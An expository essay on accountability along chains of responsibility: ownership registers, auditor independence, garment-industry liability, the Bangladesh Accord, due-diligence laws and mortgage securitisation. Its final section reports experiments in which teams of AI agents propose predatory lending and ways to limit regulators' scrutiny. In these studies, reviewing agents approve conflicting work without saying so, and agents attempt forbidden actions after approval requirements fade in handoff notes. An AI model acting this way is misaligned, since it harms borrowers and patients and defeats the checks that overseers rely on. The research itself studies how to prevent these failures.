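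In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting American companies from reporting their owners. It made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026, and the final rule took effect three days later, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) also exempts Americans who help these companies register.

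FinCEN will also delete information that Americans have already reported. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) states that this applies to the information of anyone the agency reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because the entry is linked to an American passport or driving licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule a victory for common sense and argued that it relieves millions of law-abiding owners of a burdensome duty "without compromising our national security".

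Critics reply that the rule defeats the purpose of the law. FACT Coalition's *Senators, Law Enforcement Groups, and Transparency Advocates Condemn Final Rule* (2026) reports objections from lawmakers of both parties. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says the rule exempts 99.9 percent of businesses and the deletion, due by February 2027, could destroy evidence of unsolved crimes. The states argue that FinCEN had no authority to rewrite the law this way, skipped required steps and did not give a reasonable explanation.

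The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while the case continues, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started it. If the states win, American companies might have to report again. The Act itself is still in force, and the US Supreme Court declined in October to hear two challenges to it, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

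The Treasury's argument about cost is reasonable, since nearly all of these companies are honest and the database existed too briefly to show whether it reduced crime. Its claim about security is harder to accept, because a foreign criminal who doesn't want to report an existing company can form a new one in Delaware that has no duty to report its owners. Agents in Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming were among the most careless in the first round of Global Shell Games.

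### Who pays the checker, and who verifies the result

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that it matters who pays auditors. The same auditors reported more honestly when the plant could neither choose nor pay them, although the higher fee, the bonuses and the repeat measurements also contributed. But independent pay is not enough to ensure accurate records. The Alliance worked for the clothing brands, not the factories, yet its records were wrong about a third of the committees that Boudreau visited. It had accepted documents from the factories, whereas the colleges in Gujarat took their own measurements.

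An audit also depends on who chooses what to check. In Gujarat the regulator set the list of pollutants, so an auditor couldn't please a client by leaving one out. Loblaw chose what its inspectors would check at Rana Plaza, and it left out the building's structure.

Repeat checks can be inexpensive. The colleges re-measured only a fifth of the readings, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

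Ownership is harder to re-check than smoke because nobody can measure who controls a company. But an investigator can compare separate records, and is more likely to discover a false name in a register if the company's bank has a different one. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* points out that American banks must still ask many corporate customers who owns them. FinCEN granted some relief from that duty in February 2026. Once FinCEN deletes its own data on American owners, it can no longer compare those names with the banks' records.

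## Before-and-after evidence on making the top of the chain liable

Honest audits and accurate registers can show where a danger is, but someone still has to pay to remove it. The party nearest the danger often can't afford to, just as lenders could not afford to buy back their bad loans from investors. Unions and legislators have therefore tried to shift the cost to parties that have money and can choose whom they deal with. Some of these attempts began long enough ago that we can compare conditions before and after them.

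### The jobbers' agreements

In early twentieth-century New York, companies called jobbers designed and sold clothes but paid contractors to sew them. Contractors needed little money to start a workshop, and many competed for orders by cutting wages. In 1926 a commission appointed by the state's governor reported, "By whatever name he may call himself, the jobber controls working conditions." *Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains* (Anner, Bair and Blasi, 2012) describes how the garment workers' union made jobbers accept responsibility for those conditions through contracts known as jobbers' agreements.

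A jobber who signed had to pay contractors enough to cover union wages, plus a reasonable amount for overhead and profit. Suppose sewing a dress cost $2 in labour at union rates and the contractor wanted another 60 cents for overhead and profit. The jobber could bargain over only the 60 cents. Contractors could still compete by working faster or better, but not by paying their workers less.

The agreements also required a jobber to use only unionized contractors and to register them, usually for three years. The jobber could add a contractor only when all the registered ones were fully supplied with work, and could drop one only for poor quality or late delivery. The union therefore knew which workshops were sewing for which jobber, whereas the organizers at Tazreen had to search the ashes for labels to find this out.

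Jobbers paid for pensions, health insurance and holidays through union-managed funds, so workers kept these benefits if a contractor went bankrupt. If a contractor closed without paying its workers, the jobber typically owed them up to two weeks' wages. An independent arbitrator settled disputes, and the union could strike against jobbers who sent work to unregistered shops.

By the late 1930s, according to Anner and colleagues, the industry offered safe and secure jobs with reasonable hours and decent pay. Even Barry Goldwater, a conservative senator and retailer, defended the system in Congress, and in 1959 Congress exempted the clothing industry from a new ban on such contracts.

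The agreements can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Congress also strengthened unions in 1935 and set a national minimum wage in 1938, and there was no similar industry without jobbers' agreements to serve as a comparison. Jobbers later moved their orders to non-union workshops in the American South and then to Mexico and the Caribbean, where the union could not follow. The agreements collapsed in the last quarter of the century, and sweatshops reappeared. This is some evidence that the agreements had been holding up standards, although cheap imports would have put pressure on wages in any case.

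Jobbers paid the higher labour costs, and could probably pass some of them on to customers because their unionized competitors faced the same costs. A company that raises wages alone doesn't have this advantage. In 2010 Knights Apparel began making university clothing under the Alta Gracia brand at a Dominican factory that paid 3.5 times the prevailing wage. Two years later the brand was struggling to make a profit. University bookstores had stocked less of it than expected, and its competitors paid far lower wages.

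### Stopping shipments and billing the brand

The "hot goods" rule, part of the 1938 U.S. minimum wage law, also gives clothing companies a reason to care about their contractors' wages. It prohibits shipping goods across state lines if the workers who made them did not receive the minimum wage or overtime pay.

Suppose a contractor owes its workers $15,000 and has just finished $300,000 worth of dresses for the spring season. If the Department of Labor blocks the shipment, the brand may lose the whole order while it argues about who is at fault. Making sure the workers get their $15,000 is much cheaper. But the law protects a buyer who acted in good faith and relied on the producer's written assurance, so a brand can sometimes avoid the rule by collecting the right paperwork.

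In the late 1990s the department used this threat to make clothing companies monitor their contractors. Anner and colleagues report that the programme reduced minimum wage violations in California and New York. In the department's data, a contractor's ability to renegotiate its price appeared to matter more than even the most effective monitoring. However, much of the industry was moving abroad in those years, and the contractors that survived may have differed from those that closed.

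California has gone further by making brands directly liable for unpaid wages. A 1999 law made clothing companies guarantee the wages their contractors owed, but a study six years later found that weak state enforcement had limited its benefits. The law also left room for dispute about which companies it covered. In 2021 the state passed SB 62, which was meant to help roughly 45,000 garment workers, according to Ropes & Gray's *California Adopts Garment Worker Protection Act Creating New Obligations for Manufacturers* (2021).

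SB 62 applies to any company that orders clothes from a California factory, "regardless of the layers" in between, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Garment Worker Protection Act Frequently Asked Questions*. Brands can no longer avoid liability by adding an intermediary. The law also bans most piece-rate pay, in which workers earn a fixed amount per garment, and requires brands to keep their contracts and price records for four years.

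The biggest change is how much a worker can collect from one company. Suppose a factory closes owing a sewing worker $10,000, and one manufacturer had placed 20 percent of the factory's orders. Under the earlier rules, that manufacturer would have owed about $2,000, and the worker would have had to find the others. Now the worker can collect the full $10,000 from any manufacturer or brand that was using the factory at the time. The company that pays can then try to recover the money from the contractor and the other buyers, so it bears the risk that the contractor has nothing left to collect.

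CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, objected that a company could end up paying for work done under someone else's contract by people it had no control over. A brand can't control the pay on another brand's order, but it can choose a factory with a good record, and it can pursue the other buyers more easily than a sewing worker can.

There is little evidence so far that SB 62 has changed behaviour. The US Department of Labor found wage violations at 85 percent of the 77 Southern California contractors it investigated in 2016, and at 80 percent of just over 50 in 2022, the law's first year. With such small samples, chance could easily explain the difference. Some of the 2022 cases probably concerned work done before the law took effect. If brands respond by moving orders out of California, some of the workers the law protects will lose their jobs.

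### The Accord, clause by clause

After Rana Plaza collapsed in 2013, two international union federations signed the Bangladesh Accord, a five-year contract with clothing brands from Europe, North America and elsewhere. About 200 brands eventually joined. Like the jobbers' agreements, the Accord bound the buyer as well as the factory.

Its arbitration clause let the unions bring a complaint against a brand before a committee of brands and unions with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could appeal to an arbitrator, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrator's decision. The brands had accepted a duty in writing, which avoided the problem that had defeated the Rana Plaza victims in Canada. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to make their suppliers repair their factories on time. Both cases ended in settlements,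 and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

Brands paid for the inspections according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each, but a chief safety inspector, who had to be independent of brands, unions and factories, ran the programme. The inspections covered fire safety, wiring and the building's structure, so no brand could leave out structural checks as Loblaw had. The Accord published each factory's inspection report and repair plan, normally within six weeks. If inspectors found an immediate danger, they had to tell the factory, the workers' representatives and the brands at once.

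If a factory refused to make repairs, every Accord brand that bought from it had to warn it and eventually stop ordering. Losing all of these customers could close a factory that might survive losing one. Danske's Estonian branch faced a similar threat when the last banks handling its dollar payments withdrew.

Brands also promised to agree to prices and terms that let factories afford repairs, and to keep buying from Bangladesh at similar volumes for at least two years. They had to require factories to keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs stopped production, and respect workers' right to refuse to enter a dangerous building.

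The members of the Alliance stayed out of the Accord because they worried about open-ended legal liability. The table compares the two programmes.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enforce a brand's promises | Unions, through binding arbitration | The Alliance itself |
| Role of unions | Half of the votes on the governing committee | Advice only |
| Inspection results | Published | Published |
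| Penalty for a factory that refused repairs | Loss of orders from all members | Loss of orders from all members |
| Paying for repairs | Brands had to agree terms that made repairs affordable | Brands could offer loans |

### Repairs, and who paid for them

By March 2017 the two programmes covered 2,256 factories with about 3.2 million workers, according to *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017), a brief from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Each reported that factories had fixed about 75 percent of the problems inspectors found, but only 79 factories, or 3.5 percent, had fixed everything and passed a final inspection. Structural repairs lagged well behind electrical ones. By the end of 2018, both reported that about 90 percent of the problems had been fixed.

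These figures don't show that a binding agreement works better than a voluntary one. In 2017, 94 percent of Accord factories were behind schedule, compared with 35 percent of Alliance factories, but the two programmes collected their data differently. Many factories also supplied members of both programmes. The programmes put nearly the same pressure on factories, so similar repair rates are unsurprising. The main difference was what happened when a brand broke its commitments, which the published repair rates don't measure.

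Neither programme reached far into subcontracting. The Stern Center had counted more than 7,100 export factories in Bangladesh, so the programmes covered less than a third of them, though about 63 percent of the workers. The Accord required brands to disclose subcontractors, but a brand could list only those it knew about. Dropping a dangerous factory could also leave its workers worse off. By April 2017 the programmes had suspended or expelled 205 factories, and some former customers no longer had any power to improve them.

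Repairs cost an estimated $250,000 to $350,000 per factory, and the factories seem to have paid most of it. On the LSE's business blog, Ashwin, Kabeer and Alexander describe interviews with 152 Bangladeshi factory managers. None reported receiving a loan or other help with safety improvements, and managers said buyers were paying lower prices than before.

Ineke Zeldenrust of the Clean Clothes Campaign, which helped oversee the Accord, replied that factories and brands had signed 1,645 plans for financing repairs, and that only 127 factories had asked for help. Alexander answered that some managers had not wanted to report a lack of support because they feared damaging their relationships with buyers. Managers have a reason to exaggerate their burden in an interview, but a supplier that depends on a brand's next order cannot easily hold the brand to its promise.

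Workers noticed the improvements. The same researchers surveyed 1,500 workers and found that 96 percent of those in Accord and Alliance factories felt safe there, and 90 percent said they could refuse to enter a building that seemed unsafe, which the workers at Rana Plaza could not do.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath, in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, estimated the combined effect of all the post-2013 reforms. They used national surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in other industries. They weighted those industries so that their earlier record matched the garment industry's.

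The researchers report on VoxEU that working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations on an index that included health, safety and non-wage benefits. Compared with what was expected, women's wages were about 20 percent higher in 2013, no different in 2015 and 25 percent lower in 2016. Men's wages hardly changed. By 2016, women were also working 3.4 more hours a week and were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract.

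These estimates don't isolate the Accord's effect. The government raised the garment industry's minimum wage by 77 percent in December 2013, from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month, then left it there for five years while prices rose. This could explain part of both the early gain and the later loss. Buyers may also have become warier of Bangladesh, and the surveys include factories outside both programmes. Still, we would expect this pattern if factories had to pay for safety while buyers refused to pay more for clothes. In that case, women bore part of the cost of the reforms through lower wages and less secure jobs.

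Factory owners and the government opposed an indefinite foreign inspection programme, and a Bangladeshi court threatened to close the Accord's office. In 2020 the office's work passed to a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which brands, unions and factory owners share control. Factory owners now help govern the body that inspects their factories, but unlike the plants in Gujarat, they don't each choose and pay their own inspector. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018.

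The brands' binding promises have lasted longer. Brands and unions signed a successor, the International Accord, in 2021 and extended the programme to Pakistan in 2023. In November 2023 they renewed the agreement for three years, with an automatic extension for another three.

### Laws that require companies to check

The Accord binds only companies that sign it. France, Germany and the European Union have passed laws that require large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains and act on what they find, a duty known as due diligence.

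France's 2017 law requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm by their subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers. Unions and campaigners can ask a court to order a better plan. In December 2023, a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to map its risks more precisely after a union complained about undocumented workers at the company's subcontractors. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025.

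Victims can claim damages under the French law, but they must prove that a failure in the plan caused the harm. After a factory fire, for example, families would have to show that a better plan would have saved their relatives. France's constitutional court removed the fines from the law before it took effect because the duties were too vague to punish.

Germany's supply chain law relies on fines and gives victims of a breach no new right to damages. It has applied since 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and since 2024 to those with at least 1,000. The largest companies can face fines of up to 2 percent of their annual turnover.

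A German company must regularly check its direct suppliers, but it has to check suppliers further down only if it has "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation there. This rewards companies for not knowing about violations, although public reports can count as knowledge. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish companies' reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations.

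### How the European Union cut back its directive

The EU passed a broader law in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, and narrowed it before any company had to comply. The table summarizes the changes made by *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026).

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
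| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Lawsuits by victims | Common EU rules on liability | Each country's own rules |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |

The new thresholds may exempt about 70 percent of the companies that the law would have covered, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). As a last resort, companies also no longer have to end a supplier relationship, but they must suspend it while they keep seeking a solution.

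European legislators argued that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to check them. They also wanted to protect small suppliers from the long questionnaires that every large customer can send them. The argument about size fits Shavell's theory of when to make a richer party liable.

But the problem may be worse among smaller, lesser-known companies. In the records that Caro and colleagues studied, lesser-known buyers' orders went to unauthorized factories far more often than those of well-known brands. If European buyers are similar, the directive now leaves out many of the companies with the least control over their orders.

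Supporters of removing the common liability rules argued that national governments should decide such matters. Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) notes that many companies and trade groups had lobbied for the removal. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which opposed the cuts, replies that the 2024 text was already a compromise, and that a single EU-wide liability rule was clearer for businesses as well as victims.

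Victims have also lost a provision in the 2024 version that required courts in the EU to apply the directive's liability rules even when a foreign country's law otherwise governed the claim. That would have helped people in the position of the Karachi families, whose case against KiK in Germany depended on Pakistani law. Member states can still adopt such a provision, but the directive no longer requires them to. It still entitles victims to full compensation if a national court holds a company liable for breaching its duties.

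The new version also changes what a company has to find out. The company must start with reasonably available information, which generally means information it can get without asking its suppliers, and then investigate the areas where serious harm seems most likely. This should work for well-known dangers, such as fire in Bangladeshi garment factories. It is less likely to expose a diverted order that nobody has written about. The middleman in Caro and colleagues' study learned where orders had gone only because its employees asked. Under the directive, a company that takes appropriate steps and still misses a problem faces no penalty.

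Companies will bear the direct costs and may try to pass them on to suppliers, as brands apparently did in Bangladesh. Since the rules won't apply until 2029, nobody can yet compare conditions before and after. By July 2031, the Commission must review whether the thresholds are right.

### Making the buyer of a loan answer for it

American law used to protect people who bought other people's debts. Suppose a household bought a $5,000 furnace on credit, and the dealer sold the contract to a finance company. If the furnace never worked, the household still had to pay the finance company, as long as the company had bought the contract in good faith and without knowing about the problem. The household could sue the dealer, but the dealer might have disappeared.

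In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission changed this with its holder rule, which took effect the next year. Sellers must now put a notice in consumer credit contracts that lets a customer raise the same complaints against whoever holds the contract as against the seller. If the household has paid $1,000, it can refuse to pay the remaining $4,000 and claim back up to $1,000. The finance company can lose what the contract is worth but generally no more, so it has a reason to avoid dishonest dealers and can estimate its worst loss.

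This kind of rule, called assignee liability, did not stop investors from buying consumer debt. Most loans that car dealers arrange carry the notice, and investors have bought bonds backed by car loans for decades. The comparison is rough because many other things affect the market for car loans, but it counts against the claim that investors will not accept any liability for how a loan was made.

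The holder rule covers credit for goods and services, so it leaves out ordinary home mortgages. In 1994 Congress made buyers of mortgages liable for the original lender's conduct if the loans had very high interest rates or fees. Lenders mostly kept their loans below the rates and fees that triggered this liability, and the law did not cover most of the lending in the subprime boom.

Georgia went further in October 2002. Its law let borrowers with high-cost mortgages sue whoever held the loan, and it set no clear limit on damages for some claims. An investor could therefore lose more than the loan was worth. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's announced that it would not rate bonds backed by Georgia mortgages because it could not estimate the risk. Without ratings, lenders had trouble selling the loans, and some left the state. In March the legislature limited the damages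 and protected investors who had taken reasonable care to avoid buying high-cost loans.

Other states passed milder laws. *The Impact of Local Predatory Lending Laws on the Flow of Subprime Credit* (Ho and Pennington-Cross, 2006) found that a typical law had little effect on the number of applications or loans, although strict laws could have large effects. The laws combined assignee liability with limits on fees and penalties, so these results don't show how much the liability alone mattered. Federal regulators also exempted national banks from many of these laws in 2004, and house prices were rising quickly almost everywhere.

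The contrast between the holder rule and Georgia's law suggests that a limit on damages matters a great deal. Investors can price a known maximum loss, but Georgia's rating problem arose because nobody could calculate the possible loss. If investors demand higher interest to cover their liability, honest borrowers pay for part of the protection.

### Checking that borrowers can repay

After the financial crisis, Congress required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that each borrower could repay. Under the rule that took effect in January 2014, lenders must check income or assets against documents such as tax returns or pay slips. The couple who borrowed $200,000 after one of them lost a job could no longer get a loan based on an unverified income figure.

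Borrowers can sue a lender that breaks this rule. If they face foreclosure, they can also use the violation to reduce what they owe, even if another company now owns the loan. This reduction can include up to three years of interest and fees, along with other damages and legal costs. On a $200,000 loan at 6 percent, three years of interest is roughly $35,000.

Lenders can largely avoid this risk by making "qualified mortgages", which must meet certain standards. At first, a borrower's total debt payments generally could not exceed 43 percent of income, though loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy were exempt. Regulators later replaced this limit with one on the loan's price relative to the market.

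*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) used the 43 percent limit to measure the rule's effect on mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for which the limit mattered. Lenders charged 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more for loans above the 43 percent limit, or $500 to $750 a year on a $500,000 loan. About 15 percent of the affected loans were no longer made, and 20 percent of the remaining borrowers took on less debt.

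Lending fell more at companies that relied on outside brokers or other third parties to find borrowers, as one would expect if a lender trusts an intermediary's checks less once it is liable for them. This is some of the clearest evidence that liability at one link changes how companies treat the link below.

The benefits were more modest. DeFusco and colleagues estimated that the same reduction in debt would have lowered defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. Their estimate covers the 43 percent limit but not the proof-of-income requirement, which may have prevented more bad loans. Lenders had already become more cautious after 2008, so simply comparing defaults before and after 2014 would credit the rule with earlier changes. The measurable cost fell on borrowers who paid more or could not get a loan.

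### Keeping 5 percent of the risk

Congress also tried to make the companies that package loans care about the loans' quality. American companies that securitize loans must generally keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk, and may not sell or hedge that share for a set period. The rule has applied to home loans since December 2015 and to other assets since December 2016.

A company can satisfy the rule by keeping either 5 percent of every slice of the bonds or a bottom slice worth at least 5 percent of the total. Suppose it packages $100 million of loans and the pool loses $3 million. The company loses $150,000 if it kept 5 percent of every slice, but the whole $3 million if it kept a $5 million bottom slice. The second option therefore gives it a much stronger reason to reject bad loans.

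The rule exempts most of the loans that prompted it. In 2011 regulators proposed to exempt only very safe home loans, with requirements that included a 20 percent down payment. Lenders and housing groups objected that this would shut out buyers without savings. The final rule exempts pools made up of qualified mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could satisfy the rule with their guarantees as long as they remained under government control and had government financial support.

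In February 2018, the federal appeals court in Washington created another exemption for managers of collateralized loan obligations, which are funds that pool loans to companies and sell investors claims on the payments. Many managers buy these loans on the open market, and the court ruled in *Loan Syndications and Trading Association v. SEC* that a manager that does so can't "retain" a risk it never held. A bank that packages its own loans still has to keep 5 percent of the risk.

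The ruling showed how hard it is to decide who should bear the risk. The manager of a $500 million fund chooses every loan in it but may have little money of its own, so keeping $25 million of the risk could force it to borrow or close. Investors have the money but rely on the manager to choose the loans. Supporters of the ruling could point out that managers often earn part of their fees only if the fund performs well, which gives them some reason to choose carefully.

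Europe has had its own 5 percent rule since 2011. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed waiving it for some deals in which a public body holds or guarantees a large enough share of the first losses. This could encourage lending, but it would shift some of the risk of bad loans from the bank to taxpayers.

*The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2020) tested whether the American rule made loans safer. It examined mortgages on commercial property, such as offices and shops, and used a comparison group to account for changes in the wider market. After the rule took effect, borrowers had to put up more of their own money, and their properties earned more income relative to the loan payments. Interest rates on the loans also rose markedly.

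These loans looked safer when lenders made them, but Furfine did not show that fewer of them eventually defaulted. Keeping 5 percent also would not protect against a mistake that everyone shares, such as misplaced confidence in house prices before 2008. The rule gives a company a reason to use what it knows about a loan, but commercial borrowers apparently paid higher interest rates as a result.

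## Experiments on teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents show some of the same accountability losses as human chains, even though agents earn nothing by cutting corners and so shouldn't be affected by many of the incentives that weaken those chains. Agents also have no money to lose, unlike a bank that keeps part of a loan's risk. Researchers can study accountability loss in these teams more closely than anyone could at Tazreen or Danske, because they can run the same team dozens of times and read every message.

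### Consultants and programmers

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with a single agent running the same model, mainly Anthropic's Opus 4.1. In each of its 12 tasks, business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, the agents acted as a consulting firm and wrote a proposal for a client, in scenarios taken from major enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

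One client was a bank that wanted higher profits from consumer loans. In a blog post about the experiment, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It also planned how to limit scrutiny from regulators. Shen and colleagues compare this scenario to Countrywide's conduct. Countrywide paid $335 million for steering minority borrowers into costlier loans.

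Teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. An AI model graded the ethics of the consulting proposals on a seven-point scale based on Anthropic's published principles for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. They refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals and also found the teams' work less ethical, though by a somewhat smaller margin.

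Refusing had little effect inside a team. When an agent declined to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it. Similarly, a company formation agent who turns away a customer prevents little if the customer can easily go to another firm.

Dividing the work also hid its purpose. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only searched the web or projected revenue did not. Sub-agents tended to ignore requirements that managers left out of their assignments, and managers left out ethics, so control loss occurred at the first link in the chain.

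The gap depended heavily on the model. It nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks with the newer Opus 4.5, but stayed the same for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap with two OpenAI models, though one of them, GPT-4.1, already had low ethics scores when working alone. Team structure mattered much less. Across 90 randomly drawn consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, hierarchical teams scored only slightly differently from flat ones.

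### Eight coders and one manager

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) returned to the sepsis task in *Aligning AI Teams* to find out why teams behave differently. The agents received 400 patient records and built software that decides whether to treat a patient, which costs $4,000, or discharge them, which costs $500. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

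Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14 people. With any software, the agents had to choose between exceeding the budget and missing patients who, according to their instructions, would die.

In the basic team, a manager divided the software into eight modules and assigned each to a different coder. The coders could not message one another. The table shows how many points lower the teams' average safety scores were than a single agent's. The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught or, for the news recommender, the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

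| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

A 59-point drop means missing about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

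### Measuring diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a problem because others could act. To measure it, they had an AI model read every agent's transcript and answer yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had run the complete software on real patient records and whether it had seen the software miss sepsis cases. If it had seen missed cases, further questions covered whether it tried to fix the problem, said that someone else should, or argued that no fix was needed. The model could answer yes only if it quoted evidence from the transcript.

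With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete software less often than single agents and discovered the harm less often. Teams that discovered it were also less likely to try to fix it. The scoring favoured the teams, because a team got credit for each step if any one of its nine agents took that step.

The researchers then checked whether these behaviours explained the safety gap. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams. The gap fell to 18 points after accounting for testing, 17 after adding discovery, and 4 after adding attempts to fix the problem. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

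That figure is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of team but not who tested or fixed the software. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its answers. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

The coders may have followed their instructions properly. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited can also cause harm. But when all eight coders stay within their modules, none of them takes responsibility for the patients.

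### Why reviews failed and a safety lead worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried having separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager approve each module. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

One reason may be that reviewers, in the transcripts Shen and colleagues read, tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one case, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximized misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the request without mentioning the difference.

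A group chat helped some teams much more than others. It raised the sepsis score by 54 points with Mythos Preview, almost to the level of a single agent, but by only 16 points with Opus 4.7 and not at all with Opus 4.6. A chat lets agents report a problem without settling who has to solve it. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't work reliably either.

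In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The table shows the average gain over the basic team on the sepsis task, and how much of that gain came with more testing, discovery and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain in points | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
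| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The two changes seem to work differently. A safety lead made it more likely that someone would test the complete software and repair it. The specification barely affected that likelihood, but apparently led coders to make more cautious decisions within their own modules.

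The safety lead resembles the monitors that Thompson proposed for human organisations. Unlike the safety committees in Bangladeshi factories, it could act on what it found. But catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more patients and going further over budget.

The combination also worked best on the news task, although teams running Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent. In consulting teams running Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise ethics scores above a single agent's.

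### Holding the delegating agent responsible

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegation makes agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. The researchers gave the requests to six models, first working alone and then in pairs in which one agent could delegate to the other. Pairs carried out harmful requests more often than single agents for four of the models, but less often for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Delegation may not explain all of the increase, because the researchers also put the delegating agents under pressure to finish the task.

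The researchers then warned the delegating agent that it would be held responsible for everything its sub-agent did. The warning greatly reduced the harm with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-5, the harm increased, apparently because the delegating agent wrote instructions that looked safer and the sub-agent accepted them more readily. Plambeck and Taylor's theory predicts a similar response from suppliers that face more audits. But the researchers tried the warning on only these two models, and the agents had no money or orders to lose.

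### Instructions and documents that lose content

A requirement can also weaken as agents pass it on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent notes that nobody has approved sending a confidential summary outside the company. The handoff note still mentions the missing approval, but as a formality rather than a reason to stop, and the next agent tries to send the summary.

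Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes in which the reviewing agent had correctly identified such an obstacle. After a simulated series of summaries, the requirement had weakened or disappeared in 97 percent of cases, and the next agent attempted the forbidden action in 32 percent. Leaving the approval to a later agent led to the forbidden action more often, in 61 percent of cases, even though it weakened the requirement less often, in 77 percent.

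Restoring the full requirement to a set of damaged notes reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85 percent to zero. However, the researchers had prescribed what kind of note the agents wrote, and under the last agent's instructions, a caveat alone was not a reason to stop. The percentages therefore show how much harm vague notes can do, but they don't measure how often agents write them.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured what happens to a document over 20 edits. It tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers and recipes. Every second edit was meant to reverse the one before it and restore the original. For example, a model split a ledger by type of expense and then merged it again. Each edit began in a new session, so the process resembles a chain of 20 agents that each see only the current document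 and their own instructions.

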